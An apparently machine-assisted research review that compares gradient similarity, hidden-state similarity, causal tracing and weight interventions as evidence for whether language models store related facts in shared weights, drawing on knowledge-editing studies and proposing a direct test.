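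Readers also need to know which function the study differentiated, whether it summed or averaged over tokens, and which adjustments it made. With each fact's answer probability and gradient length, they could see which cosines depend on gradients close to zero.

For each pair of facts, a study could also save the dot product and the two squared gradient lengths for every weight matrix. Other researchers could then calculate the dot product and cosine for any layer or the whole model without running the model again. Hinterleitner and colleagues saved these numbers because they are enough to calculate the cosine for any combination of matrices. Computing them took about four hours, while their random projections took more than 900 hours.

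## Do similar hidden states measure the same thing?

Hidden-state similarity measures only part of what gradient similarity measures. For a single weight matrix, gradient similarity depends on both the inputs and the error signals, while hidden-state similarity reflects only the inputs. Even so, Baser and colleagues compared the two directly and found that hidden-state similarity predicted the side effects of knowledge edits better, with a fraction of the computation. But they measured how much other answers changed, whether or not the changes were correct, and their editing methods modified the model at about the same place as the hidden states they compared.

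### Two ways to compare hidden states

Hidden-state similarity is the cosine between two prompts' hidden states at a chosen layer and token, usually the last token of the subject's name. Computing it doesn't require a target answer, a loss or a backward pass.

The similarity between hidden states depends heavily on how the prompts are worded. The hidden state at "DiCaprio" is the same in "DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "DiCaprio speaks" because the relation comes after the name, so the cosine there is exactly 1. The same was true for Jet Li and the negated prompt. If the relation comes first, as in "The mother of Leonardo DiCaprio is", the hidden state at his name can also reflect the relation.

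Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of vectors that describe the same examples, such as the hidden states and the gradients of 1,000 facts. Let X be a matrix with one row per fact for the first set, and Y the same for the second, with each column's average subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. We get the same number by writing out a table of dot products between all pairs of facts for each set, and taking the cosine between the two tables. CKA is therefore high when the pairs of facts that look similar in one set also look similar in the other.

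For example, take the capital and currency of France, and the capital and currency of Japan. Suppose the hidden states depend only on the country, and are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the gradients depend on both the country and the relation, they might be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which gives a CKA of 0.71. If they depended only on the relation, the CKA would be 0.

Rotating one set of vectors doesn't change the dot products within it, so it doesn't change the CKA. Two sets can therefore have a CKA of 1 even if each fact's vector in one set is at right angles to its vector in the other.

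### The input half of a gradient

For one matrix and one token, the gradient cosine is the cosine of the inputs times the cosine of the error signals. The input to an MLP's first matrix is the token's hidden state after a rescaling step, so hidden-state similarity is close to the cosine of the inputs.

At the output matrix, hidden states are enough to predict how logits change. A token's logit is the dot product of its row in the matrix with the final hidden state h, so the gradient of the logit with respect to that row is h. If we train only this matrix on a fact with a one-token answer, the change in a token's logit for a second fact, with hidden state h′, is (h·h′)/(h·h) times the change for the first. With h = (2, 1) and h′ = (1, 1), the ratio is 3/5, so training that raises the logit for "Syria" by 5 for the first prompt raises it by 3 for the second.

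Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, used this relationship to forecast forgetting. They corrected one mistake at a time in three models and tried to predict which of 3,600 previously learned examples the model would then get wrong. In one case, they corrected FLAN-T5's answer to a question about research methods. This lowered the logits for "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78, which made no difference to that question. But about a tenth of the change carried over to a question about whether two sentences were duplicates, which changed the model's answer from "duplicates" to "not duplicates".

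The table gives F1 scores for three kinds of forecast. F1 combines the share of forecasts that were right with the share of forgotten examples that the forecast identified, and a perfect score is 100.

| Forecast based on | BART0, output layer trained | BART0, whole model trained | FLAN-T5, output layer trained | FLAN-T5, whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own hidden states | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
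| How often each example is forgotten | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 48.4 |
| A separately trained encoder | 79.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 51.5 |

The model's own hidden states worked fairly well when only the output layer changed. When the whole model changed, they did worse than listing the examples that the model often forgets. We would expect this, because the final hidden state contains no information about how the earlier layers will change.

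Jin and Ren didn't test gradient similarity, which they considered too slow and no easier to interpret. Their results therefore don't show whether gradients would have done better.

### Predicting the damage from edits

Baser and colleagues' hidden-state score, CLaRE, is the cosine similarity between two facts' hidden states at the last token of the subject's name. They take the hidden states from the last layer that causal tracing had linked to factual recall, about a third of the way up the model.

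Their collection has 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. For each of three models, they took 1,000 pairs of facts, edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the other changed. They did this with ROME, MEMIT and three later methods of the same general type (PRUNE, RECT and AlphaEdit). They measured both the absolute change in the log-probability of the unedited fact's original answer and the length of the change in its full vector of logits. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across the five editing methods.

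| Model | Change measured in | GradSim | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Original answer | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT2-XL | All logits | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Original answer | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | All logits | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama3 8B | Original answer | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama3 8B | All logits | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

Hidden states did better than gradients in all 30 comparisons and were about 2.7 times as fast to compute. In Llama3, a full gradient for one fact takes up 32 gigabytes and a hidden state takes up 16 kilobytes, which comes to about 367 terabytes and 187 megabytes for the whole collection. Random projection would remove most of the difference in storage, but computing each gradient would still require a backward pass.

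Facts with a similarity below about 0.7 hardly changed. Above that, the changes grew quickly and varied more from pair to pair. Baser and colleagues suggest that 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, may mark the point where facts start to share part of the model's internal space. A simpler explanation is that most pairs have a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, so 0.7 may just be where unusually similar pairs begin.

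They also list pairs that had high similarity but, in their view, changed very little. In one good example, an edit to GPT2-XL that moved Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" as Sweden's capital by only 0.07, although the two facts had a similarity of 0.88. But the list also includes a change of 1.43 in the log-probability of "Polish" as Poland's official language. A change of that size alters the probability by a factor of about four, which could lower it from 0.8 to 0.19.

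The facts with the most close neighbors are mostly about film stars and singers in GPT-J, and mostly about countries in GPT2-XL and Llama3. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship has a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. These are counts of similar hidden states, not of measured changes, although Baser and colleagues describe them as the number of facts that an edit "affects". The score seems to depend heavily on what kind of thing the subject is. It would help to compare it with a much simpler score, such as whether both subjects are countries or both are actors.

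### How fair was the comparison?

Baser and colleagues compared hidden states at roughly the place where the editing methods change the model. How far a ROME edit spreads depends on the inputs there, whereas GradSim uses the gradients of all the weights, most of which the edit doesn't change. Hidden-state similarity and GradSim therefore differ in both the type of measure and the part of the model covered. A gradient cosine for only the edited layer would separate the effects of these two differences.

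The outcomes also leave out the direction of each change. Suppose five facts have GradSim scores of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 with an edited fact, and the log-probabilities of their original answers change by 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. GradSim has predicted these changes perfectly, because an edit lowers the probability of the edited fact's old answer, so a higher score should mean a larger drop. But the absolute changes are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and their rank correlation with GradSim is zero. How much this matters depends on how many of the real pairs had negative scores.

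Measuring the change in all the logits also counts changes that don't affect the model's probabilities. If an edit raised each of GPT2-XL's 50,257 logits by 1, every probability would stay the same, but the length of the change would be about 224. Hidden states look best on this outcome, with an average correlation of 0.88 across the models and editing methods, compared with 0.78 on the change in the original answer. GradSim's average falls less, from 0.55 to 0.50, but is still well below that of hidden states.

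Qin and colleagues instead tested whether the related fact moved towards its correct new answer. Hidden states at the subject's name can't show this for a fact and its negation, because they are the same for both. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that gradient similarity is more useful for predicting correct updates, and input similarity for predicting damage.

The choice of pairs probably raised all the correlations. Baser and colleagues picked pairs with a wide range of logit changes after an AlphaEdit edit. Most random pairs would probably change very little, and including more extreme cases raises a correlation. In a simple linear case, a correlation of 0.5 among random pairs becomes about 0.76 in a sample with twice the spread of changes. This raises the correlations for both measures, so it casts more doubt on their exact values than on the finding that hidden states did better.

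The choice of layer seems to matter less. The correlations were highest around the layer identified by causal tracing, but those at a layer a third of the way up were within 0.015 of the best layer's in every case. Baser and colleagues point out that the peak matches the region where causal tracing locates facts. But the editing methods also modify that region, so the peak may only show where the edits happen. Testing a method that edits later layers would show whether the peak moves too.

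There is also an unexplained discrepancy. Baser and colleagues give a second set of correlations with the change in logits, broken down by layer, for what they describe as the same models, editing methods and pairs. At the chosen layer, the two sets should match, but they don't:

- Llama3's correlations are 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results.
- GPT2-XL's are 0.04 to 0.09 lower than in the main results.
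- GPT-J's are slightly higher for four editing methods and 0.11 lower for MEMIT.

A different choice of layer can't explain the gap for Llama3, because none of its layers had a correlation above 0.71. Chance is unlikely to explain it either, since with 1,000 pairs it would typically move a correlation of this size by only about 0.02. The team may have used different edits or settings for the two analyses, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. Even the lower figures for Llama3 are above GradSim's 0.39 to 0.47, though by only about half as much as the higher figures are.

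### Do gradients and hidden states rank examples alike?

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, tested how far different similarity scores agree. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and compared 12 scores on 1,000 training documents for each combination of model and dataset. The scores used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or word overlap.

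They measured agreement with CKA, with rank correlations, and with a pairwise test of whether one score could predict which of two documents another score would rank higher. Gradients and hidden states agreed little on any of these. In the pairwise test, where guessing is right 50% of the time, neither predicted the other's choices more than 65% of the time. (These were whole documents, and the hidden states came from the last layer, so short facts compared at a middle layer might agree more.)

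Scores that used the same kind of information usually agreed better. Strangely, though, gradients with and without a correction for loss curvature had a high CKA and did well in the pairwise test, but the correlation between their rankings was close to zero. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that two methods can agree on which of two documents matters more without agreeing on the overall ranking.

It is hard to see how that could be true for a single query. The pairwise test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a perfectly reversed ranking counts as perfectly predictable. If one score predicts how another orders 75% of pairs, the two rankings agree on either 75% or 25% of pairs, which is a Kendall correlation of 0.5 or −0.5. An average near zero suggests that the correction left the order mostly intact for some queries and mostly reversed it for others. Curvature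 can do this, as the earlier example with two weights showed.

*GRADIENTSPACE* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) compared text embeddings with gradients on 500 pairs of sentences, using LLaMA-2 7B. It found that sentences with similar embeddings didn't reliably have similar gradients, but it shows this only in a plot and doesn't give a correlation.

They also sorted training examples into groups with similar gradients, then tested ways of choosing the right group for a new example. Comparing the example's text embedding with each group's average embedding chose the right group 95.1% of the time, almost as often as comparing gradients (96.4%). Text embeddings therefore seem to be a good guide to broad groups, such as finance or stories, even if they are a poor guide to individual pairs.

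An older study found a large advantage for hidden states on one task. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether each method could match a test example to a training example of the same class. On sentences labeled with one of five emotions, matching by hidden states in Llama-2 7B was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 26.7% for gradient dot products and 33.2% for the better of two influence functions. On math problems, all the methods were right at least 98% of the time.

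Two examples can belong to the same class without either influencing the other much. So Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples each method picked, and hidden states again did better on emotions and on a grammar task. But they didn't test the gradient cosine, so some of the gap may come from a lack of normalization.

### Similar states without shared knowledge

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, provide a useful test of whether similar internal geometry means shared knowledge. They trained models from scratch on two languages and added 2,048 invented facts, controlling how often each fact appeared in each language. They then fitted the equation

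accuracy in A = α + β_A × exposures in A + β_B × exposures in B

The ratio β_B/β_A measures how much seeing a fact in language B helps the model answer in language A, compared with seeing it in A. Averaged over both directions, it was only 0.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 360 million parameters, and 5.9% in one with 7 billion.

English and Arabic differ in many ways, so the team also trained a model on two copies of English. The copies had the same grammar and word pieces, but each word piece had a different token number in each copy. The ratio was −2.6%, so the model transferred essentially nothing.

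The two copies' word embeddings nevertheless had a similar structure, and a linear transformation could largely align them. But the embeddings of matching tokens weren't close to each other. CKA could mislead in a case like this because it ignores rotations, whereas the cosine between matching tokens would correctly be low.

High cosine similarity may not be enough either. In another experiment, Gaber and colleagues trained a model to give matching English and Arabic passages similar activations, and the ratio was still only 2.5%. But they averaged the activations over chunks of text, so the hidden states for individual facts may have remained quite different.

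Transfer improved a lot when the two copies of English shared part of each token's embedding. The ratio was 8.6% with 20% shared and 82.7% with 50% shared. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team changed how many weights the copies shared and saw the effect on learning. When matching embeddings started out identical but could then diverge, the ratio was 78.6%.

These results also make it more plausible that models store some facts separately for each language. That could partly explain why Qin and colleagues found almost no gradient similarity between English and Chinese versions of the same fact.

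In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented facts and on questions that require two facts. The questions had the form "France, capital, mayor", where the model has to work out "Paris" internally before it can name the mayor. At first, the hidden states for the same intermediate entity were scattered, and the model couldn't answer new combinations. Later these states clustered, and the model could answer many of the new combinations.

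Clustering was a better sign of success than whether the hidden state contained the intermediate entity. The team could read the right one from that state 92.1% of the time even before the model could answer new questions.

But clustering wasn't enough for the model to answer correctly. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "capital" is the same whatever relation comes next. From that state, the model could answer some questions but consistently failed others because their second fact had never been the second step of a question in training, even if the model had learned that fact on its own.

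### When to use each measure

Hidden states seem better for predicting how much a ROME-style edit will disturb other facts. They are close to the inputs that determine how far the edit spreads, and comparing them takes little enough compute to be practical for thousands of facts.

Gradients are better than hidden states for predicting whether a small training step will make another answer more or less likely. Hidden states can't predict this alone because they leave out the error signals. Gradients also cover every layer that the training will change. For larger edits, nobody has compared how well the two measures predict whether related facts will change to the right answer.

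A study could also report the cosine of the inputs and the cosine of the error signals separately for the edited layer. We expect the input cosine to better predict the size of a change, and the error-signal cosine to help predict its direction.

Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show that two facts share weights. In the three-weight model from earlier, the inputs have a cosine of 0.9 whether the model stores the facts separately or together. The inputs for Lyon and Marseille had a cosine of 0, even though both answers depended on the same two weights.

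Baser and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the model stores two facts in similar subspaces, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The hidden state at a layer is the input to the next weights, and it doesn't show which of those weights the answer depends on. To find that out, researchers have to change the weights or switch them off.

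## Can causal tracing and direct interventions show that storage is shared?

Causal tracing can't show that two facts share storage, but direct interventions on the weights could. Causal tracing finds the hidden states that carry a fact's answer through the model, and these are in much the same place for most facts. Researchers have also undone or transplanted the weight changes that store newly taught facts, which is closer to testing for shared storage. So far they have done this only for whole sets of facts at once, not for one fact in a pair.

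### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced together with ROME, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researcher saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
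3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but replaces the hidden state at one token and one layer with the saved clean version. The model then computes the rest as usual.

The indirect effect measures how much that one hidden state helps:

indirect effect = P("Seattle") in the restored run − P("Seattle") in the corrupted run

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that, for this prompt, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one hidden state raised the corrupted-run probability to 0.401, the indirect effect would be 0.4, or about 43% of the probability that the noise had removed.

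Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

They also repeated the test with the MLPs at that token held at their corrupted values. Restoring a hidden state in the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one higher up worked almost as well as before. This is good evidence that the model needs the middle MLPs to recall the fact.

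Causal tracing is weaker evidence about any particular layer, because a restored hidden state includes everything that earlier layers added to it. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) points out that replacing activations can't show whether a component retrieves information or only passes it on.

### Why the same layer isn't the same storage

Gradient similarity compares two facts and estimates how a change to the weights would affect their answers. Causal tracing examines one fact at a time. It keeps the weights fixed and tests which hidden states carry the model's current answer.

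If we trace two facts separately and their indirect effects peak in the same layer, this is weak evidence of shared storage. The average indirect effect over 1,000 facts peaks in the middle layers at the subject's last token, so many unrelated pairs will also match.

Two facts can also use the same layer without interfering with each other, as in the earlier example of Lyon and Marseille. The down-projection in GPT-2 XL takes 6,400 inputs, so up to 6,400 keys can be at right angles to one another.

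A difference between two peaks isn't good evidence of separate storage either, because rewording the prompt can move the peak. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), three prompts about the Eiffel Tower's location peaked at layers 12, 16 and 20 of GPT-2 XL. These are only a few case studies, but *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar spread in GPT-J, where formulas and descriptions of a rule peaked in layers 2 to 4 and specific instances peaked in layers 13 to 15.

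### Does tracing show where to edit?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, we might expect edits to work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the indirect effect of restoring the MLP outputs in five neighboring layers at a time. They then edited the fact with ROME at each of nine layers and scored the edit by

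(new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before)

The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages make the result look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures in the last layer. There was little variance for tracing to explain at the other layers.

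Their other experiments are more convincing. They used four editing methods and added four goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, the same input that causal tracing uses.

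Hase and colleagues reply that locating a fact and finding a good place to edit it are different goals. Causal tracing shows where hidden states carry the information, while an edit only has to override that information somewhere. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. This is a good defense of causal tracing, but it also means a successful edit doesn't confirm where the fact was stored.

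Wang and Veitch (2025) give a clear example of this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, though it concerns truthfulness and not individual facts. Earlier work had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as encoding truthfulness, and editing them made its answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch optimized the edits, editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time, and for five of them the edit was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model.

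Later studies of knowledge editing mostly agree that causal tracing is a poor way to choose which layer to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing a whole dataset at one fixed layer. On CounterFact, edits to GPT-2 XL scored 100% with the best layer for each fact and 98.7% with the fixed layer. The gap was larger on a set of biographies (89.0% and 82.6%), but the layer chosen by causal tracing scored only 68.9% there. The best layer for editing therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the fact, so it is weak evidence of where the model stores a particular fact.

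Datta and colleagues also chose which layers to edit using the gradients for the old and new answers, without making any trial edits. This worked better than causal tracing. That makes sense, since gradients measure how the answers respond to changes in the weights.

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at the layers and words with larger tracing effects, which seems to contradict Hase and colleagues. But it compared averages over many facts, while they compared individual facts. Both results can be right if tracing finds a generally useful region but doesn't distinguish between facts within it.

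Causal tracing seems more reliable for choosing which token to edit than for choosing which layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order. The subject's last token did best in both tracing and trial edits. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trial.

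### Undoing what a model has learned

When researchers teach a model a new fact, they know which weights changed and can change them back. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts they are trained on?*, used this to study facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". After training on this fact, OLMo 7B could also generate the statement that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, although the training text didn't mention this.

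They propose that three kinds of component work together to produce the implied answer, and test for each kind with a different intervention. Each test measures the change in R, the log-probability of "Japanese".

- Informative components store the new fact as weight changes. Copying such a component's trained weights into the original model should raise R.
- Upstream components turn the question into an input that brings out the new fact. Replacing their output with a constant should lower R more when the later layers have their trained weights than when they have their original ones.
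- Downstream components turn the retrieved fact into the final answer, here from "Tokyo" to "Japanese". Such a component keeps its original weights but receives the input it would get if the earlier layers were trained, and this should raise R.

Testing every component separately would take many runs, so Feng and colleagues use a first-order approximation. For informative components it is

informative score ≈ gradient of R · (trained weights − original weights)

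where both the gradient and the weight change cover only that component. After a single small gradient step on the fact, this score would be proportional to the dot product of the fact's gradient and the gradient of R, so gradient similarity for one component is a small-step version of it. The difference is that Feng and colleagues use the weight change that training actually produced, while GradSim uses two gradients from a model that already knows both facts.

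They taught the model the home cities of 20 invented people and tested it on the languages spoken in those cities. In a separate experiment, they taught it facts that led from a city to a person, then asked which person was associated with the city where a landmark stands. They then reset either the first two-thirds of the layers ("early") or the last third ("late") to their original weights, and also trained new copies with one of these groups frozen from the start. The table shows the average rank of the right answer, where 0 is best and guessing gives about 9.5.

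| Weights | Person's city | Implied language | City's person | Person implied by landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Early layers reset | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Late layers reset | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| All reset | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Early layers frozen in training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Late layers frozen in training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

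The model still mostly named the right person for a city after either reset, so it seems to have stored enough of that fact in each place to answer correctly. A test that resets only one place could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the fact wasn't stored there.

With the early layers frozen, the model learned people's cities perfectly but usually failed to infer their languages. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team controlled where the model could store the facts. It supports the broader idea behind Qin and colleagues' work that where a model stores a fact affects which other answers change.

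But the two facts don't seem to need to be stored in the same place. John Doe's city has to be available early so that later layers can use it to look up the language, and the scores also suggest that this lookup happens in late layers. If so, learning one fact changes another answer without shared weights, because the model uses the two facts in sequence. The evidence comes from one model and very small sets of facts, so it would be worth repeating the experiments on a larger scale.

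In another experiment, Feng and colleagues made up two relations, "dax" (linking people to cities) and "wug" (linking people to animals), and paired each city with an animal. One copy of the model learned 80 people's dax cities and then their wug animals. The team then added the weight change from the second stage to another copy, which had learned different cities for the same people.

The average rank of the animals implied by these new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13, while that of the original animals improved less, from 8.55 to 3.30. The transplant therefore carried over mainly a way of getting from cities to animals, along with some of the memorized answers. In a test of shared storage, a transplant that brings back a second fact might likewise supply a pathway for recalling it rather than the fact itself.

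The order of training mattered too. When a model learned all the animals before the cities, it couldn't later infer animals for new people, although it had learned both sets of training facts.

### When unrelated facts become linked

Models can also learn to link unrelated facts. In *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, and that Raul lives in Paris. It may then conclude that Raul codes in Java, just as it might correctly conclude that Raul speaks French.

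The team tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model learned one fact, such as a city, about every invented person, but a second fact, such as a language, about only 20% of them. The team then checked where each model ranked the correct second fact among ten candidates for the other people. For real pairs of cities and languages, the average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13, which is almost perfect because 0 is the top rank.

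For arbitrary pairings, the average ranks ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. Only five of the candidates were answers of the right kind, and guessing among those gives an average rank of 2. Gemma's 0.19 for countries and programming languages is therefore clear evidence of a learned link, while Mistral's 2.10 for cities and mismatched languages is no better than guessing. The models do make false inferences, but much less consistently than correct ones.

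To explain the mechanism, Huang, Zhu and colleagues analyze a transformer with one attention layer. The layer has a value matrix and an output matrix, and only their product affects the answers. Merging them into one matrix doesn't limit what the model can compute, but it changes what the model learns. The two-matrix model inferred the missing answers, while the merged model only memorized its training facts.

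A simplified example shows why. Let the product matrix contain a score for each person and answer:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Java | 1 | x |

Training sets three of the scores and leaves x free. In the merged version, gradient descent favors the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here that is √(3 + x²), so x should be 0. With two matrices, gradient descent favors the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. This norm is about 2.24 when x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x = 1. The two-matrix model therefore sets x to 1 and links Raul to Java.

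When x = 1, the table is the outer product of a vector for the answers, (1, 1), and a vector for the people, (1, 1). Both of Raul's scores depend on the same entry in the second vector, so deleting that entry would remove both. The gradients of his two scores with respect to the four vector entries have a cosine of 0.5. In the merged version, each score has its own weight, so the cosine is 0. Gradient similarity correctly indicates a shared weight here, although it didn't in the earlier three-weight model.

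### A direct test

To test whether two facts, x and y, share storage, researchers could teach a model both, intervene on the weights that store x, and measure the effect on y.

1. Invent several hundred people and teach the model two facts about each, such as "Mira Voss lives in Oslo" and "Mira Voss speaks Norwegian". In control pairs, the language doesn't fit the city. Every pair has the same wording and a shared subject, and each city and language appears equally often in related and control pairs.
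2. Before any intervention, record the gradient cosine and the hidden-state cosine for each pair, layer by layer. Do this once before teaching the facts and once afterwards.
3. Undo or transplant the weight changes behind x.
4. Measure the change in the log-probability of y's answer, keeping its sign, and do the same for facts about other people.
5. Test how well each score predicts these changes in pairs that played no part in choosing the layer.

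One can undo x by saving the weights before and after teaching it and later subtracting the difference, but this mainly tests coupled change. If the difference came from one small gradient step, subtracting it reverses that step, so the gradient dot product would predict the effect on y almost by definition. The order of teaching also matters, because if the model learned x last, subtracting the difference would just return it to a state in which it already knew y.

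A test of shared weights needs a more selective intervention, similar to Elhelo and colleagues' standard. Researchers would look for a small group of neurons where resetting the weights to their values from before the teaching removes x, and copying the taught weights into the original model brings x back. They would then check whether the same reset also removes y and the same copying also restores it.

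In the three-weight model with separate storage, for example, reversing a gradient step on x would also change y, but resetting u to zero would remove only x.

To test for a shared pathway, researchers could adapt causal tracing by moving a hidden state from one prompt to another. For example, they could replace the state at "Vega" in "Vega is in the constellation" with the state at "Betelgeuse" in "Betelgeuse is in the constellation". If the model then answers "Orion", the later layers can process both stars in the same way.

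| Sense | Intervention | Result in favor | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Reset the neurons behind x, then copy them into the original model | Both answers disappear and return, while unrelated facts barely change | Only x disappears and returns, even after a search for backup copies of y |
| Coupled change | Subtract x's weight change, or train x towards a new answer | y changes more than unrelated facts do | y changes no more than unrelated facts do |
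| Shared pathway | Move x's hidden state into y's prompt | The model gives x's answer | The model gives neither answer |

Backup copies are the main problem for the test of shared weights. Feng and colleagues found that a fact can survive the loss of either the early or the late changes, so y might survive even if it had shared the neurons behind x. Copying helps because it tests whether those neurons are enough to produce y, even if y has other sources. But copying could also restore y by supplying a pathway, as the dax experiment showed, so researchers should also check whether it improves recall of facts about other people.

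*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) offers a more detailed way to compare pathways. It edits a fact with MEMIT and records which of the model's internal features change. Without a control, 94.4% of the features in the edited model's trace counted as new. When only changes larger than almost all of those seen in prompts about neighboring facts were counted, 14.0% of the features had grown stronger. Researchers could repeat this for two facts and count the features that pass the stricter test for both. But the edit also made the tool for reading the features less accurate, and an edit may create a new route to the answer instead of using the old one.

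### What researchers have already done

Researchers have already run several parts of this test. Feng and colleagues reset weights by layer, but for all the new facts together. Nief and colleagues did the most similar transplant. They taught four models invented facts about films, then swapped the trained weights into the original models at chosen tokens only. Using the trained weights just at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt restored nearly full performance, while using them at all the other tokens restored almost none of it.

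They also had a good control for wording. One model learned sentences of the right form without the facts being tested, and another learned the facts as well. Because both models had learned the format, transplanting weights from the second to the first left out most of what was learned about it. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the remaining difference was in the attention output matrices and MLPs at the last token. This experiment also moved all the facts together, so it doesn't show whether any two of them share weights.

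In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested whether measurements of a model's hidden states before fine-tuning predict how well it generalizes afterwards. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and taught models the animals for some places, such as "crab" for Paris. They then tested whether the models would also answer "crab" for Munich, which is also in Europe. They did the same for 70 relations in 11 models.

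Models generalized better when a simple linear classifier could predict the original answer, such as "Europe", from the place's hidden state before training. The correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model, and between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the names were, and the numbers of answers and training examples. Gradient similarity would have to predict generalization very well to match this, although the study compared whole relations, not pairs of facts, and didn't test gradients.

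None of these studies removed one fact's weight change and measured the effect on a second fact, or tested whether gradient similarity predicts that effect. If gradient similarity predicted the effect of subtracting a weight change but not the effect of resetting neurons, it would measure only coupled change. To support Qin and colleagues' interpretation, it would have to predict which facts fail together after a reset better than hidden states from the same layers do.

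The scores recorded before teaching provide one more check, because the model has not yet stored either fact. If a score predicts the results equally well before and after teaching, it can't depend on detecting where the facts are stored. It might still help predict where training will store them.
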